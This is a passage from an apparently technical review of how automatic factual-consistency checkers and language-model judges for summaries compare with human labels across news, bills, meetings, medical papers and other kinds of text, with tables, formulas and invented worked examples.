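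Dai and colleagues raise the same problem for summarisation research in general. More labelled summaries would narrow the intervals, but someone has to read them, and this study paid doctors $50 an hour.

### What counts as an error

Human labels also differ because researchers define consistency differently. Dai and colleagues compare two definitions. The instructions for SummEval, a set of news summaries, tell judges to consider whether a summary reproduces all the facts accurately, so a judge might mark a summary down for an omission. *TRUE* considers only whether the facts in the text agree with the source, and excludes personal and social statements.

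In a footnote to *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) acknowledge that factuality is ill-defined. There is no standard rule on whether inferences, world knowledge and implied meanings count as supported, so the answer depends on each dataset's annotators. Goyal and Durrett thought the summarisers of the time rarely produced such cases.

Newer models often produce borderline cases. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, most of them experts in detecting unsupported text, labelled summaries by ten newer language models. They used two extra labels: "questionable", where the verdict may depend on whom you ask, and "benign", for additions that the source doesn't support but that a reader would accept or welcome. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 on the clearly consistent and clearly bad summaries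 alone. It fell to 0.58 when the benign and questionable ones were included, with benign counted as consistent.

The choice of rule also changes how the summarisers rank. When only unwanted errors counted, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries were inconsistent, the fourth-lowest share of the ten. When questionable and benign cases counted too, the figure was 84% and the model dropped to joint seventh, so a checker that agrees with one rule must disagree with the other.

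Changing the rule for what counts as inconsistent can also change the labels in an existing dataset. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine sets of labelled news summaries into AggreFact. One of them, Polytope, marks omissions and repetition as well as inaccuracies. Laban and colleagues had counted omissions and repetition as inconsistencies, but Tang and colleagues did not.

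While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two datasets. For 98 of them, the datasets were FRANK and XSumFaith (which *TRUE* calls MNBM). FRANK has 1,000 BBC summaries, so if all of them are also in XSumFaith, the two sets of annotators disagreed on about one in ten. Most of these summaries contain errors, so even two groups that each marked 92% of them inconsistent at random would disagree on only about 15%. The types of error marked in the same summaries also differ greatly between the two datasets, although Tang and colleagues think this may be partly due to how they converted FRANK's categories.

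Disputed labels are also common outside news. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models check 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks covering news, meetings, science and other subjects. Two of the researchers reread each claim for which at least one model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three further model judges approved. They judged 117 labels (6.7%) wrong and another 159 claims (9.1%) ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

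Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised the scores of all nine checkers by 8 to 13 points. Each score is the average of the $F_1$ for supported claims and the $F_1$ for unsupported claims. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. These gains are somewhat inflated because the procedure checked only labels that a model disputed, so it could not find errors that favoured the models.

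Most of the disputed labels had marked a claim as unsupported. The table shows how many of those labels remained in five of the benchmarks after the review.

| Source of the claims | Unsupported claims before | Unsupported claims after | Ambiguous claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 47 | 21 | 12 |
| BBC summaries | 50 | 49 | 9 |
| Meeting summaries | 50 | 33 | 11 |
| Answers to experts' questions | 50 | 29 | 14 |
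| Scientific claims | 45 | 47 | 1 |

Poor labels don't seem to be the main reason for low agreement outside news, because the scientific claims had hardly any disputed labels and the CNN and Daily Mail news summaries had the most.

*DeepFact* (2026) gives some evidence that the labels on experts' questions are poor. It compared a new checker with the existing labels on 200 claims and found 90 disagreements, 14 of which were about sentences that could not be checked. Experts then judged 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. If the same held for all 76, about a third of the 200 labels would be wrong. But the experts could use search engines and language models, so they may have judged whether the claims were true rather than whether a given source supports them.

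### Who the annotators are

Annotators may lack the knowledge needed to read a specialist document. Bao and colleagues had to drop passages about European sports because their annotators did not know the terms. Dai and colleagues note that in most summarisation studies an "expert" is someone with experience in summarisation or language processing, not someone who would use the summary. Ramprasad and colleagues did better by hiring attorneys and doctors, but as a result the annotators' profession changes along with the text.

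Expert annotators do not always agree. In the datasets that Tang and colleagues combined, two experts who labelled single words in BBC summaries reached a kappa of only 0.35, and three trained annotators in XSumFaith reached 0.80. These figures are hard to compare because the tasks differed.

The labelling procedure also affects how much annotators agree. *UniSumEval* reports that Krippendorff's alpha for judging sentences was 0.63 on news, 0.49 on government reports and 0.42 on medical papers. Its annotators saw a language model's verdict and reasoning beside each sentence. In a test of this design, alpha was 0.28 without the model's verdict, 0.55 with it and 0.63 with the reasoning as well. The annotators rejected 19% of the errors the model flagged, so they did not simply copy it. But because they all read the same advice, their agreement is weaker evidence that their labels are reliable.

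How annotators judge summaries can even determine whether their ratings correlate positively or negatively with metrics of general summary quality. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that automatic metrics mostly did better when annotators compared summaries with a human-written one, and that some correlations were negative when they did not.

### Older and newer summarisers

News benchmarks contain many summaries by programs that are no longer used. Tang and colleagues sorted the summaries in AggreFact into three groups by type of summariser. The oldest group includes pointer-generator networks. The middle group consists of early models built on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The newest consists of BART, PEGASUS and T5, which are also old by current standards. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with a separate threshold for each dataset and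 group.

| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail: oldest | Middle | Newest | BBC: oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

QAFactEval scored almost 19 points lower on summaries from the newest summarisers than on those from the oldest, although both groups summarised CNN and Daily Mail stories. Tang and colleagues explain that the older programs made obvious errors, such as repetition, that are easier to detect. About 70% of the CNN and Daily Mail test summaries come from the oldest group, so the average over the whole set mostly measures how well a checker detects errors that current summarisers no longer make. The BBC summaries show no such decline, so newer summaries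 are not always harder to check.

The size of QAFactEval's fall depends on how Tang and colleagues chose the thresholds. When they used a single threshold for all the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval scored 67.8, a fall of about 12 points. The single threshold had the opposite effect on SummaC-Conv, lowering its score from 70.3 to 61.0. Some of the subsets are tiny. On one with 34 test summaries, the nine checkers' scores range from 18% to 97%. All nine scores are multiples of 1/34, probably because all 34 summaries have the same label.

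For every checker and every group of summarisers, the average best threshold was also higher on CNN and Daily Mail stories than on BBC stories. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the BBC summaries being more reworded, which lowers the scores of even the consistent ones. A threshold chosen on one collection will therefore suit the other badly. Dai and colleagues found the same kind of shift when they ran one checker on human-written summaries of news, chats, scientific papers and conversations between doctors and patients. Of the three measures, only balanced accuracy is affected by such a shift.

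*UniSumEval* tests the checkers on summaries by nine models, most of them large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each domain has 25 source texts, chosen because a language model had found an error in at least one of the nine summaries. These are the Pearson correlations with human scores:

| Checker | News | Lifestyle guides | Government reports | Medical papers | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
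| QAFactEval | 0.14 | 0.45 | -0.07 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.07 | 0.13 | -0.15 | -0.13 | -0.08 |
| AlignScore | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| MiniCheck | 0.24 | 0.69 | -0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Here, all four checkers agree weakly with people on news and better on lifestyle guides from the website WikiHow. QAFactEval's agreement on news is 0.14, far below the 0.58 that Ramprasad and colleagues found for summaries by GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL.

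Rare errors could be part of the reason, since people judged more than 95% of the content of most of the large models' news and lifestyle summaries consistent. But they can't be the whole reason, because a checker that asks GPT-4 for a score reached 0.65 on the same news summaries. (That figure may be flattering, because the annotators had seen a language model's verdicts.)

FaithBench is an even harder test. It includes only summaries on which popular checkers disagreed, and the best of twelve checkers reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. This selection leaves out easy cases, so 58% is a poor estimate of how a checker would do on ordinary summaries. Source length does not explain the low score, since most passages have between 106 and 380 words. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84% for a later checker on the same benchmark,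 so the labels are at least partly predictable.

These results weaken any comparison between an old news benchmark and a new benchmark from another field. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores on DiverSumm are lower partly because more powerful models wrote its summaries. A difference in summarising models can't explain the results of Ramprasad and colleagues, because the same two models summarised the news, the bills and the medical papers.

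### Falls that the error rate cannot cause

Rare errors do not lower a ROC AUC, so a lower AUC on a new kind of text needs another explanation. SummaC-ZS, for example, has an AUC of 74.5 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 48.2 on the meeting summaries in DiverSumm.

Wrong labels can lower an AUC by moving it closer to 0.5, as in the calculation for *TRUE*'s labels. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent relation for classifiers trained on unreliable labels. Seo and colleagues' review removed about a third of the "unsupported" labels from the meeting summaries. If 34% of those labels were wrong and there were no other mistakes, an AUC of 74.5 would drop to about 66, still far above 48.2. The review removed a larger share of such labels from the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so cleaner labels might widen the gap between news and meetings rather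 than narrow it.

The types of error in a dataset can also lower an AUC, and they differ even within news. Goyal and Durrett trained a checker on human labels for BBC summaries. It reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on other BBC summaries but at most 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. They conclude that summarisers make different types of error on the two datasets. However, different annotators labelled the two sets, so the checker may also have learned one group's labelling habits.

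The formula also works in reverse, converting the correlations that Ramprasad and colleagues report to approximate AUCs. QAFactEval's correlation of 0.58 on news becomes an AUC of about 0.84 (interval 0.74 to 0.91), and its 0.27 on bills becomes about 0.66 (0.54 to 0.76). The attorneys' lower agreement may explain some of this difference. The rest is either chance or a real weakness on legal text, and labels for a few hundred more bills would probably be enough to tell which.

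## Recalibration, broader training and language-model judges

The remedy depends on why agreement is lower outside news. If the only problem is that a checker's scores run higher or lower on an unfamiliar kind of text, a new threshold is enough. If its underlying models were trained on too few long or specialist sources, broader training should help. Developers can also replace the checker with a large language model that reads the source and judges whether the text is consistent with it.

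### A shifted scale and a lost ranking

Suppose a checker with a threshold of 0.5, which works well on news, scores eight summaries of bills and eight of meetings. The scores are invented.

| | Scores of consistent summaries | Scores of inconsistent summaries | ROC AUC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Best balanced accuracy at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 0.42, 0.38, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
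| Meetings | 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

With the old threshold, the checker is no better than guessing on either kind of text. It rejects every bill summary, but it still orders 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, and any threshold between 0.25 and 0.35 recovers most of the lost accuracy. On meetings it orders only 8 of 16 pairs correctly. The small gain from the best threshold for meetings is due to chance in a sample of eight summaries and would disappear with a few hundred.

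Scores do shift in scale, even within news. In AggreFact, the best thresholds were higher for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for BBC ones. But results on real legislative bills look more like those for the invented meetings. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) tested checkers on SummEdits, a benchmark for which GPT-3.5 inserted errors into sound summaries of ten kinds of text. QAFactEval had a ROC AUC of 81.4 (out of 100) on news and 56.9 on bills. SummaC-Conv had 61.1 on news and 54.5 on bills.

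A new threshold would do little for either checker on those bills. The result also suggests that QAFactEval's weak correlation with the attorneys' judgements was not just due to chance or disagreement between the attorneys, because the SummEdits labels depend on where GPT-3.5 planted errors. Planted errors may differ from the ones summarisers make, so the result supports the earlier finding but does not replicate it.

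### Estimating a system's error rate

People also use checkers to estimate how often a summariser makes errors, and a badly placed threshold can greatly distort that estimate. Godbole and Jia compared the share of claims that each checker flagged as inconsistent with the share that people flagged. The table gives these percentages for one system, Llama-2-70B, on four kinds of text.

| Text | People | GPT-4-turbo | Largest MiniCheck | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
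|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 4.8 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 26.3 |
| Summaries of recent news | 5.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 21.8 |
| Answers to search queries | 3.6 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Business descriptions | 19.5 | 28.5 | 50.8 | 58.1 |

GPT-4-turbo's estimate of the share of inconsistent claims is almost right for recent news, nearly six times too high for search queries, and too low for summaries of interviews. For one system's interview summaries, people marked 19.2% of claims as inconsistent, while GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 31.4%. The two checkers had almost the same balanced accuracy on interviews (68.5% and 68.8%), so that measure does not reveal their opposite biases.

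Let $p$ be the true error rate, $d$ the share of inconsistent claims that a checker flags, and $f$ the share of consistent claims that it flags by mistake. It then flags a share

$$\hat p_0 = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

of all claims. On interviews GPT-4-turbo had $d = 0.407$ and $f = 0.037$, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had $d = 0.627$ and $f = 0.251$. If a fifth of the claims are inconsistent, GPT-4-turbo flags about 11% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa about 33%. Solving for $p$ gives a correction:

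$$\hat p = \frac{\hat p_0 - f}{d - f},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Someone who has human labels for one system can estimate $d$ and $f$ from them and then correct the checker's estimates for other systems. For the interview summariser that people faulted on 19.2% of claims, MiniCheck-RoBERTa's 31.4% becomes (0.314 − 0.251)/(0.627 − 0.251), or 16.8%, which is much closer. But GPT-4-turbo's 6.3% becomes only 7.0%. The correction assumes that a checker catches the same share of every system's errors, and GPT-4-turbo seems to have caught only about 17% of this system's errors, against 41% overall.

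The correction also fails if the labelled sample contains few errors. Suppose four of 500 labelled claims are inconsistent, and the checker flags 10% of the consistent ones. If it happens to catch three of the four errors, a system with 22% of its claims flagged gets a corrected error rate of 18%. If it catches only one, the corrected rate is 80%. Godbole and Jia saw this when they estimated $d$ and $f$ from GPT-3.5's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, where only 0.8% of claims were inconsistent. The corrected rates for the other systems were wrong by 65.6 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 points without any correction. They advise against using the system with the fewest errors for calibration.

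They also moved the threshold in two ways, again with labels for one system at a time. One threshold made the flagged share match the error rate in the human labels, and the other maximized balanced accuracy. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the largest MiniCheck model's estimates for the other systems were from the human figures.

| Text | No change | Corrected with $d$ and $f$ | Threshold matched to error rate | Threshold for best balanced accuracy |
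|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search queries | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

On all four kinds of text, matching the error rate helped and tuning for balanced accuracy hurt. Balanced accuracy gives the few inconsistent claims as much total weight as the many consistent ones, so the threshold that maximizes it can produce many false alarms. If 5% of claims are inconsistent, a threshold that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but it flags 23.5% of all claims.

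A checker can estimate the error rate well and still judge individual summaries badly. In the invented meeting scores, a threshold of 0.5 rejects four of the eight summaries, which matches the true error rate, although the checker picks the wrong summary as often as the right one. Setting the threshold to match the true error rate makes misses and false alarms cancel out. The estimate is useful for comparing summarisers but not for deciding whether a particular medical summary is sound.

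The labels for all of this must come from the new kind of text, and most of the work is finding enough errors. If a checker catches about 70% of errors, estimating that share with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points takes 50 inconsistent claims. If 5% of claims are inconsistent, finding 50 means labelling about 1,000 claims.

### AlignScore and MiniCheck

If poor training causes the loss of ranking, better training should restore it. AlignScore, released in 2023, was the main attempt to train one checker on many kinds of data. According to Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, its training set has 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase and summarisation. Each example is converted into a context, a claim and a label for how well the context supports the claim.

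Some of the conversions were careless. Most question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so AlignScore's developers had a language model invent wrong ones, many of which turned out to be right. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed these and four unhelpful datasets and trained a newer model on about a tenth of the data. They also added examples with altered names and numbers, because AlignScore gave a claim about "Archduchess Mari Louze" 0.965 when the source had "Marie Louise", and gave 0.021 to a correct claim that wrote "2000 ft" instead of "2,000 ft". Their checker is called LIM-RA. These are some of the ROC AUCs on SummEdits:

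| Kind of text | QAFactEval | SummaC-Conv | AlignScore | LIM-RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 81.4 | 61.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Bills | 56.9 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| Scientific papers | 69.7 | 61.0 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| Meetings | 65.5 | 55.8 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Company earnings calls | 75.8 | 66.7 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Podcasts | 64.0 | 61.0 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| Average of all ten kinds | 69.4 | 59.6 | 80.6 | 84.6 |

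QAFactEval does best on news and scores 6 to 25 points lower on other kinds of text. AlignScore is about as good as QAFactEval on news but better on every other kind of text in the table, and it does better on meetings and scientific papers than on news. This is the clearest sign that broader training can remove the advantage of news. The advantage remains over bills, where AlignScore scores 19 points lower than on news and even LIM-RA scores 9 points lower.

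The table probably makes AlignScore and LIM-RA look better than they are, because their training data, like SummEdits, include errors that language models wrote. When Min and colleagues tested AlignScore on errors that summarisers had made themselves, it still agreed with people less on meetings than on news.

MiniCheck, from 2024, takes a narrower approach. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, argued that earlier checkers missed single facts within a claim and could not combine evidence from several sentences, so they generated training examples that require both. One method works from a claim to a document:

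1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this document does not support the claim.

In the other method, the researchers cut a real document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in a sentence. The researchers then delete one source sentence at a time, and GPT-4 decides which facts in the summary still follow. The same claim therefore appears with sources that support it and with nearly identical ones that do not, so shared words help the model little. The training set has only 35,000 examples, 14,000 from these methods and the rest from ANLI.

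Tang, Laban and Durrett tested MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets with human labels. (Godbole and Jia used a later version with eleven.) The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with the same threshold for every dataset.

| Text | SummaC-ZS | QAFactEval | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 51.1 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
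| BBC summaries | 61.5 | 62.1 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Interview summaries | 69.5 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| Meeting summaries | 71.0 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | 62.8 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Steps in a model's reasoning | 85.3 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| Search engines' answers | 69.7 | 73.2 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| ChatGPT's claims | 75.2 | 66.1 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
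| Answers to experts' questions | 55.2 | 56.0 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| Long answers | 77.6 | 80.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| Average | 67.9 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 |

MiniCheck beats SummaC-ZS on nine of the ten datasets and QAFactEval on all ten, and it nearly matches GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Its largest gains over SummaC-ZS, though, are on news, at 19 points on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 13 on BBC ones. Its average gain on the other eight datasets is under 5 points. The older checkers also do worst or nearly worst on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so this benchmark shows no advantage on news that broader training could remove.

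A bad threshold alone does not explain those low news scores. AlignScore accepted 93% of the inconsistent CNN and Daily Mail summaries in Godbole and Jia's data, which is consistent with scores that run too high, but it also ranked summaries poorly. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (Agarwal, 2024) reports ROC AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold, for summaries from the same collection. The larger version of AlignScore reached only 55.8, compared with 69.1 for the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L and 67.3 for MiniCheck. Tang, Laban and Durrett also found that tuning the threshold for each dataset gave much the same results as a fixed one. Most checkers give scores close to one end of the range or the other, so small changes in the threshold affect few verdicts.

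Agarwal tested broader training more directly. He trained three models on about 338,000 examples from eleven datasets, which included science questions and how-to guides but no conversations, and let the models read up to 2,048 tokens at once. These are ROC AUCs for one of them, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, before and after training:

| Text | Before | After | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
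| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 66.0 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| BBC summaries | 73.3 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Interview summaries | 77.6 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Meeting summaries (MeetingBank) | 78.9 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Meeting summaries (QMSum) | 72.7 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| Search engines' answers | 66.7 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Answers to experts' questions | 58.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 |

The gains are uneven: training lowered the score on interviews and on one set of meetings. Agarwal attributes his models' weakness on conversations to the lack of conversations in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because he reports that MiniCheck's claims came from Wikipedia and its real documents from news articles, yet MiniCheck did better on all three sets of conversations. Training in combining scattered evidence may have mattered more than training on the same kind of text.

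Every checker and GPT-4 score close to 60 on the dataset of answers to experts' questions. Earlier reviews found many doubtful labels in that dataset, so better training may not raise the scores much.

### Detectors trained on one dataset

Newer detectors mark the words that the source does not support. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines nine human-labelled test sets, with 6,461 texts, and runs seven detectors on them. The table gives $F_1$ scores for the overlap between the words marked by each detector and those marked by people. One detector is a Llama-2 model trained on RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and business descriptions with human labels. LettuceDetect is a smaller model trained on the same data. PsiloQA's training data are answers that other language models wrote. GPT-5-mini was only prompted.

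| Task | Share of words unsupported (%) | RAGTruth model | LettuceDetect | PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a supplied passage | 4.1 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.072 | 0.603 |
| Text from structured data | 4.0 | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.089 | 0.528 |
| Summaries | 29.4 | 0.469 | 0.541 | 0.359 | 0.495 |
| Translations | 13.6 | 0.398 | 0.382 | 0.216 | 0.435 |
| Answers without a passage | 21.0 | 0.367 | 0.324 | 0.338 | 0.402 |
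| Biographies | 22.7 | 0.354 | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.525 |
| Average | | 0.518 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.498 |
| Standard deviation across tasks | | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The RAGTruth model has the highest average score, but only because it scores well on the tasks it was trained on. Even among summaries, it scores 0.835 on those from RAGTruth but 0.323 on those from FaithBench. GPT-5-mini has the second-highest average, and its scores vary least between tasks.

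Comparisons across the rows are less reliable because $F_1$ depends on how common errors are. For a detector that catches a share $d$ of unsupported words and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the others, $F_1$ over all the words together is

$$F_1 = \frac{2pd}{pd + (1-p)f + p}.$$

A detector that flags 70% of unsupported words ($d = 0.7$) and 10% of supported words ($f = 0.1$) has an F1 of 0.28 if 3% of the words are unsupported, as in RAGTruth's summaries. With the same $d$ and $f$, its F1 is 0.77 if 47% are unsupported, as in the benchmark's older BBC summaries.

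SHAM-Bench seems to calculate $F_1$ for each text and then average, which adds a second distortion. A text with no errors scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks a single word, so a detector that rarely marks anything would do well where most texts are sound. The error rate can raise or lower the average, depending on how often the detector marks text, and this partly explains the low variation in GPT-5-mini's scores. Comparisons between detectors on the same texts avoid this problem. On FaithBench's summaries, GPT-5-mini scored 0.493 for whole sentences, MiniCheck 0.378 and AlignScore 0.348. On RAGTruth's summaries, MiniCheck scored higher than GPT-5-mini, 0.730 to 0.569.

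Huang and Lane also found that the trained detectors tended to reproduce the error rates of their training data. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's training summaries, and the model trained on them marked too little text as wrong elsewhere. About 96% of PsiloQA's training texts contain an error, and the model trained on those marked too much. Part of the failure to transfer may therefore be a shift in scale, which a new threshold could correct in a detector that gives scores. The RAGTruth model only lists the words it rejects, so it has no threshold to adjust.

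Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer from narrow training data in *InFi-Check*. They had language models write accurate claims about news stories and encyclopedia articles, then inserted one error at a time using nine methods, such as swapping two names, reversing cause and effect, or turning a forecast into a fact. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 15,660 examples to find the evidence, name the type of error, explain it and correct it. The table compares the model based on Qwen3-8B with the original Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 on six other benchmarks. Each figure is the average of the $F_1$ scores for supported and unsupported claims, in per cent.

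| Text | Qwen3-8B | After training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines' answers | 66.1 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Answers to experts' questions | 55.6 | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| Answers to general questions | 78.4 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Steps in a model's reasoning | 83.2 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Interview summaries | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Meeting summaries | 74.2 | 78.5 | 87.6 |
| Average | 72.5 | 83.7 | 85.9 |

Training on news and encyclopedia text alone improved the model on every benchmark. A second version, trained on the same examples but only to answer yes or no, had a much lower average score on these six benchmarks, so learning to name and explain errors seems to have helped the first version transfer to other kinds of text. This weakens the claim that a checker works only on the kinds of text it was trained on.

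However, the gains were smallest on interviews and meetings, and the version based on Llama reached only 65.8 on meetings, below MiniCheck's 77.8. None of the six benchmarks consists of bills or medical papers. The scores also can't be compared with those from the original LLM-AggreFact. MiniCheck gets 72.9 on experts' questions here, but its balanced accuracy on them in the original was 59.0. The gap is so large that the labels probably differ as well as the measure.

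### Current language models as judges

GPT-5-mini's steadiness across tasks suggests that a prompted general model may need less adjustment to new text than a trained checker. Much of the benefit comes from reasoning before answering. In Huang and Lane's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's average from 0.425 to 0.498 and that of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.298 to 0.442. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 75% of the passages that people had marked. A newer model, GPT-5.4, attributed 64% of the complete misses to labelling errors. But no person checked those classifications, and a language model may be too lenient in judging another's mistakes.

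Several 2026 studies have compared more recent judges with human raters on text other than news, and the results differ widely. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) had two people and an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate 100 answers to public health questions. On the criterion it calls factual consistency, the two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 with each other, while the model had kappas of 0.06 and 0.17 with them. The paper rates faithfulness separately, and on that criterion the model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. Faithfulness usually means support from the source, so the low kappas may concern a property other than source support.

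*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) had two experts check statements against Cochrane's systematic reviews. Their kappa was 0.52 on whether the statements were supported, and GPT-5.4-mini agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The gold standard has only 129 such labels. The researchers also used it to compare models, prompts and settings, so the best combination will likely agree with experts somewhat less on new statements.

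The highest agreement comes from *DocScope* (2026), which tests models on long documents. When judges decided whether single facts were consistent, their kappas with the human labels were 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7. Length alone therefore does not prevent current judges from agreeing with people, at least when each decision concerns one fact.

These three studies can't show whether current judges agree with people less outside news, because none of them includes news for comparison. The studies also differ in what they ask the judge to rate and in how common errors are, which affects kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which reviews two years of such work, has to draw on agreement rates, kappas and correlations, and these can diverge on the same data.

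Language-model judges learn many facts in training, so they may accept a true claim that the source does not support. The older checkers largely lack this weakness. In the earlier made-up trial, the fall in deaths was not statistically significant, so a summary stating that the drug reduced mortality is inconsistent with the source. If later trials had proved that the drug saves lives, a model that had read about them might accept the summary anyway. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the effect was small when they tested GPT-4o-mini on altered Wikipedia passages, but that is an old model, and the passages were short.

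The effect could be larger in medicine, where a judge may have been trained on hundreds of papers about the same drug, and smaller for last week's news or an obscure bill. Judges' agreement with people would then vary between kinds of text for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Public benchmarks may hide this effect. Agarwal warns that developers may have trained large models on the benchmarks, deliberately or not, which would raise their scores on familiar datasets.

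Researchers could measure the effect by altering specialist sources in the same way. They could reverse the main result of a trial report, then give the judge the altered report with a summary of each version. A judge that relies on the source should accept only the summary of the altered version. Comparing well-known trials with unpublished ones, altered in the same ways, would show how much of a judge's verdict comes from the source and how much from memory.
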